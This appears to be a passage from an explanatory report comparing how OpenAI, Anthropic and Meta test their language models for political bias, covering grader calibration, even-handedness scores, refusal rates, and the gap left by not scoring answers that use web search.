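Each group sees a lean towards its opponents, as Sharma, Liao and Xiao's results would suggest. The grader's scores almost match the tenants' scores, so they reflect the tenants' standard. Pooling the human scores could hide this, especially if most of the volunteers were tenants. The tester can subtract 0.11 from the grader's scores to bring them to the midpoint, but should also check individual summaries, because a correct average can hide large errors in both directions. If the two sides rank the summaries in completely different orders, no grader can agree with both, so the tester should report the two sets of scores separately.

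### What the companies' own tests cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published results on political bias, but none has published a score for the slant of answers that rely on web search.

| Test | Main measure | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Five kinds of bias in answers to about 500 prompts | Excluded |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equal quality of answers to 1,350 pairs of opposite requests | Not mentioned |
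| Anthropic, April 2026 | Whether over 600 prompts about the US midterms trigger a search | On, but without a score for slant |
| Meta, April 2025 | Refusals and strong political lean | Not mentioned in published accounts |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) excludes web search from its test because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. The test covers 100 topics, with five questions on each, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks whether an answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, states political opinions as the answering model's own, covers one side more than another, or refuses to respond without good reason.

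Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. Strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. Because no search took place, these results are evidence that a question's wording can slant an answer without changing the sources, as with the gap of 0.14 in the Eastmere example. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors.

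OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 1% of the political ones were biased.

Anthropic's test gives a model two requests from opposing positions, such as persuasive essays for each party's healthcare policy, and checks whether the answers are equally helpful. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports these scores for even-handedness:

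| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison is not quite equal because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably affect the result, and that scores may vary between runs by more than the reported margins of error.

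A model can also score high when each of its answers is one-sided. For example, it passes if it writes an excellent essay for landlords and an equally good one for tenants. Anthropic separately measures whether answers mention opposing views, and found that 46% of Claude Opus 4.1's did. It is hard to call this a failure, since many of the prompts asked for a one-sided argument.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. In a separate test of web search, they searched for 92% and 95% of the midterm prompts, so users with election questions usually get an answer based on search results. If the even-handedness score measures answers written without search, it covers the less common case for such questions.

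Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports Meta's announcement that Llama 4 refuses to respond on fewer than 2% of debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The researcher Jesse Dodge objected that refusals are an important part of a usable model. A lower refusal rate is not evidence of neutrality, because a model can answer every question with the same slant. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reports two claims by Meta that are more relevant: unequal refusals affected less than 1% of responses, and Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3.

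OpenAI's set of questions could be adapted to measure how retrieval affects slant, since it already has five wordings for each topic. The company would need to run the questions once with search on and once with a saved set of pages, then publish the gap in slant between wordings for each run.
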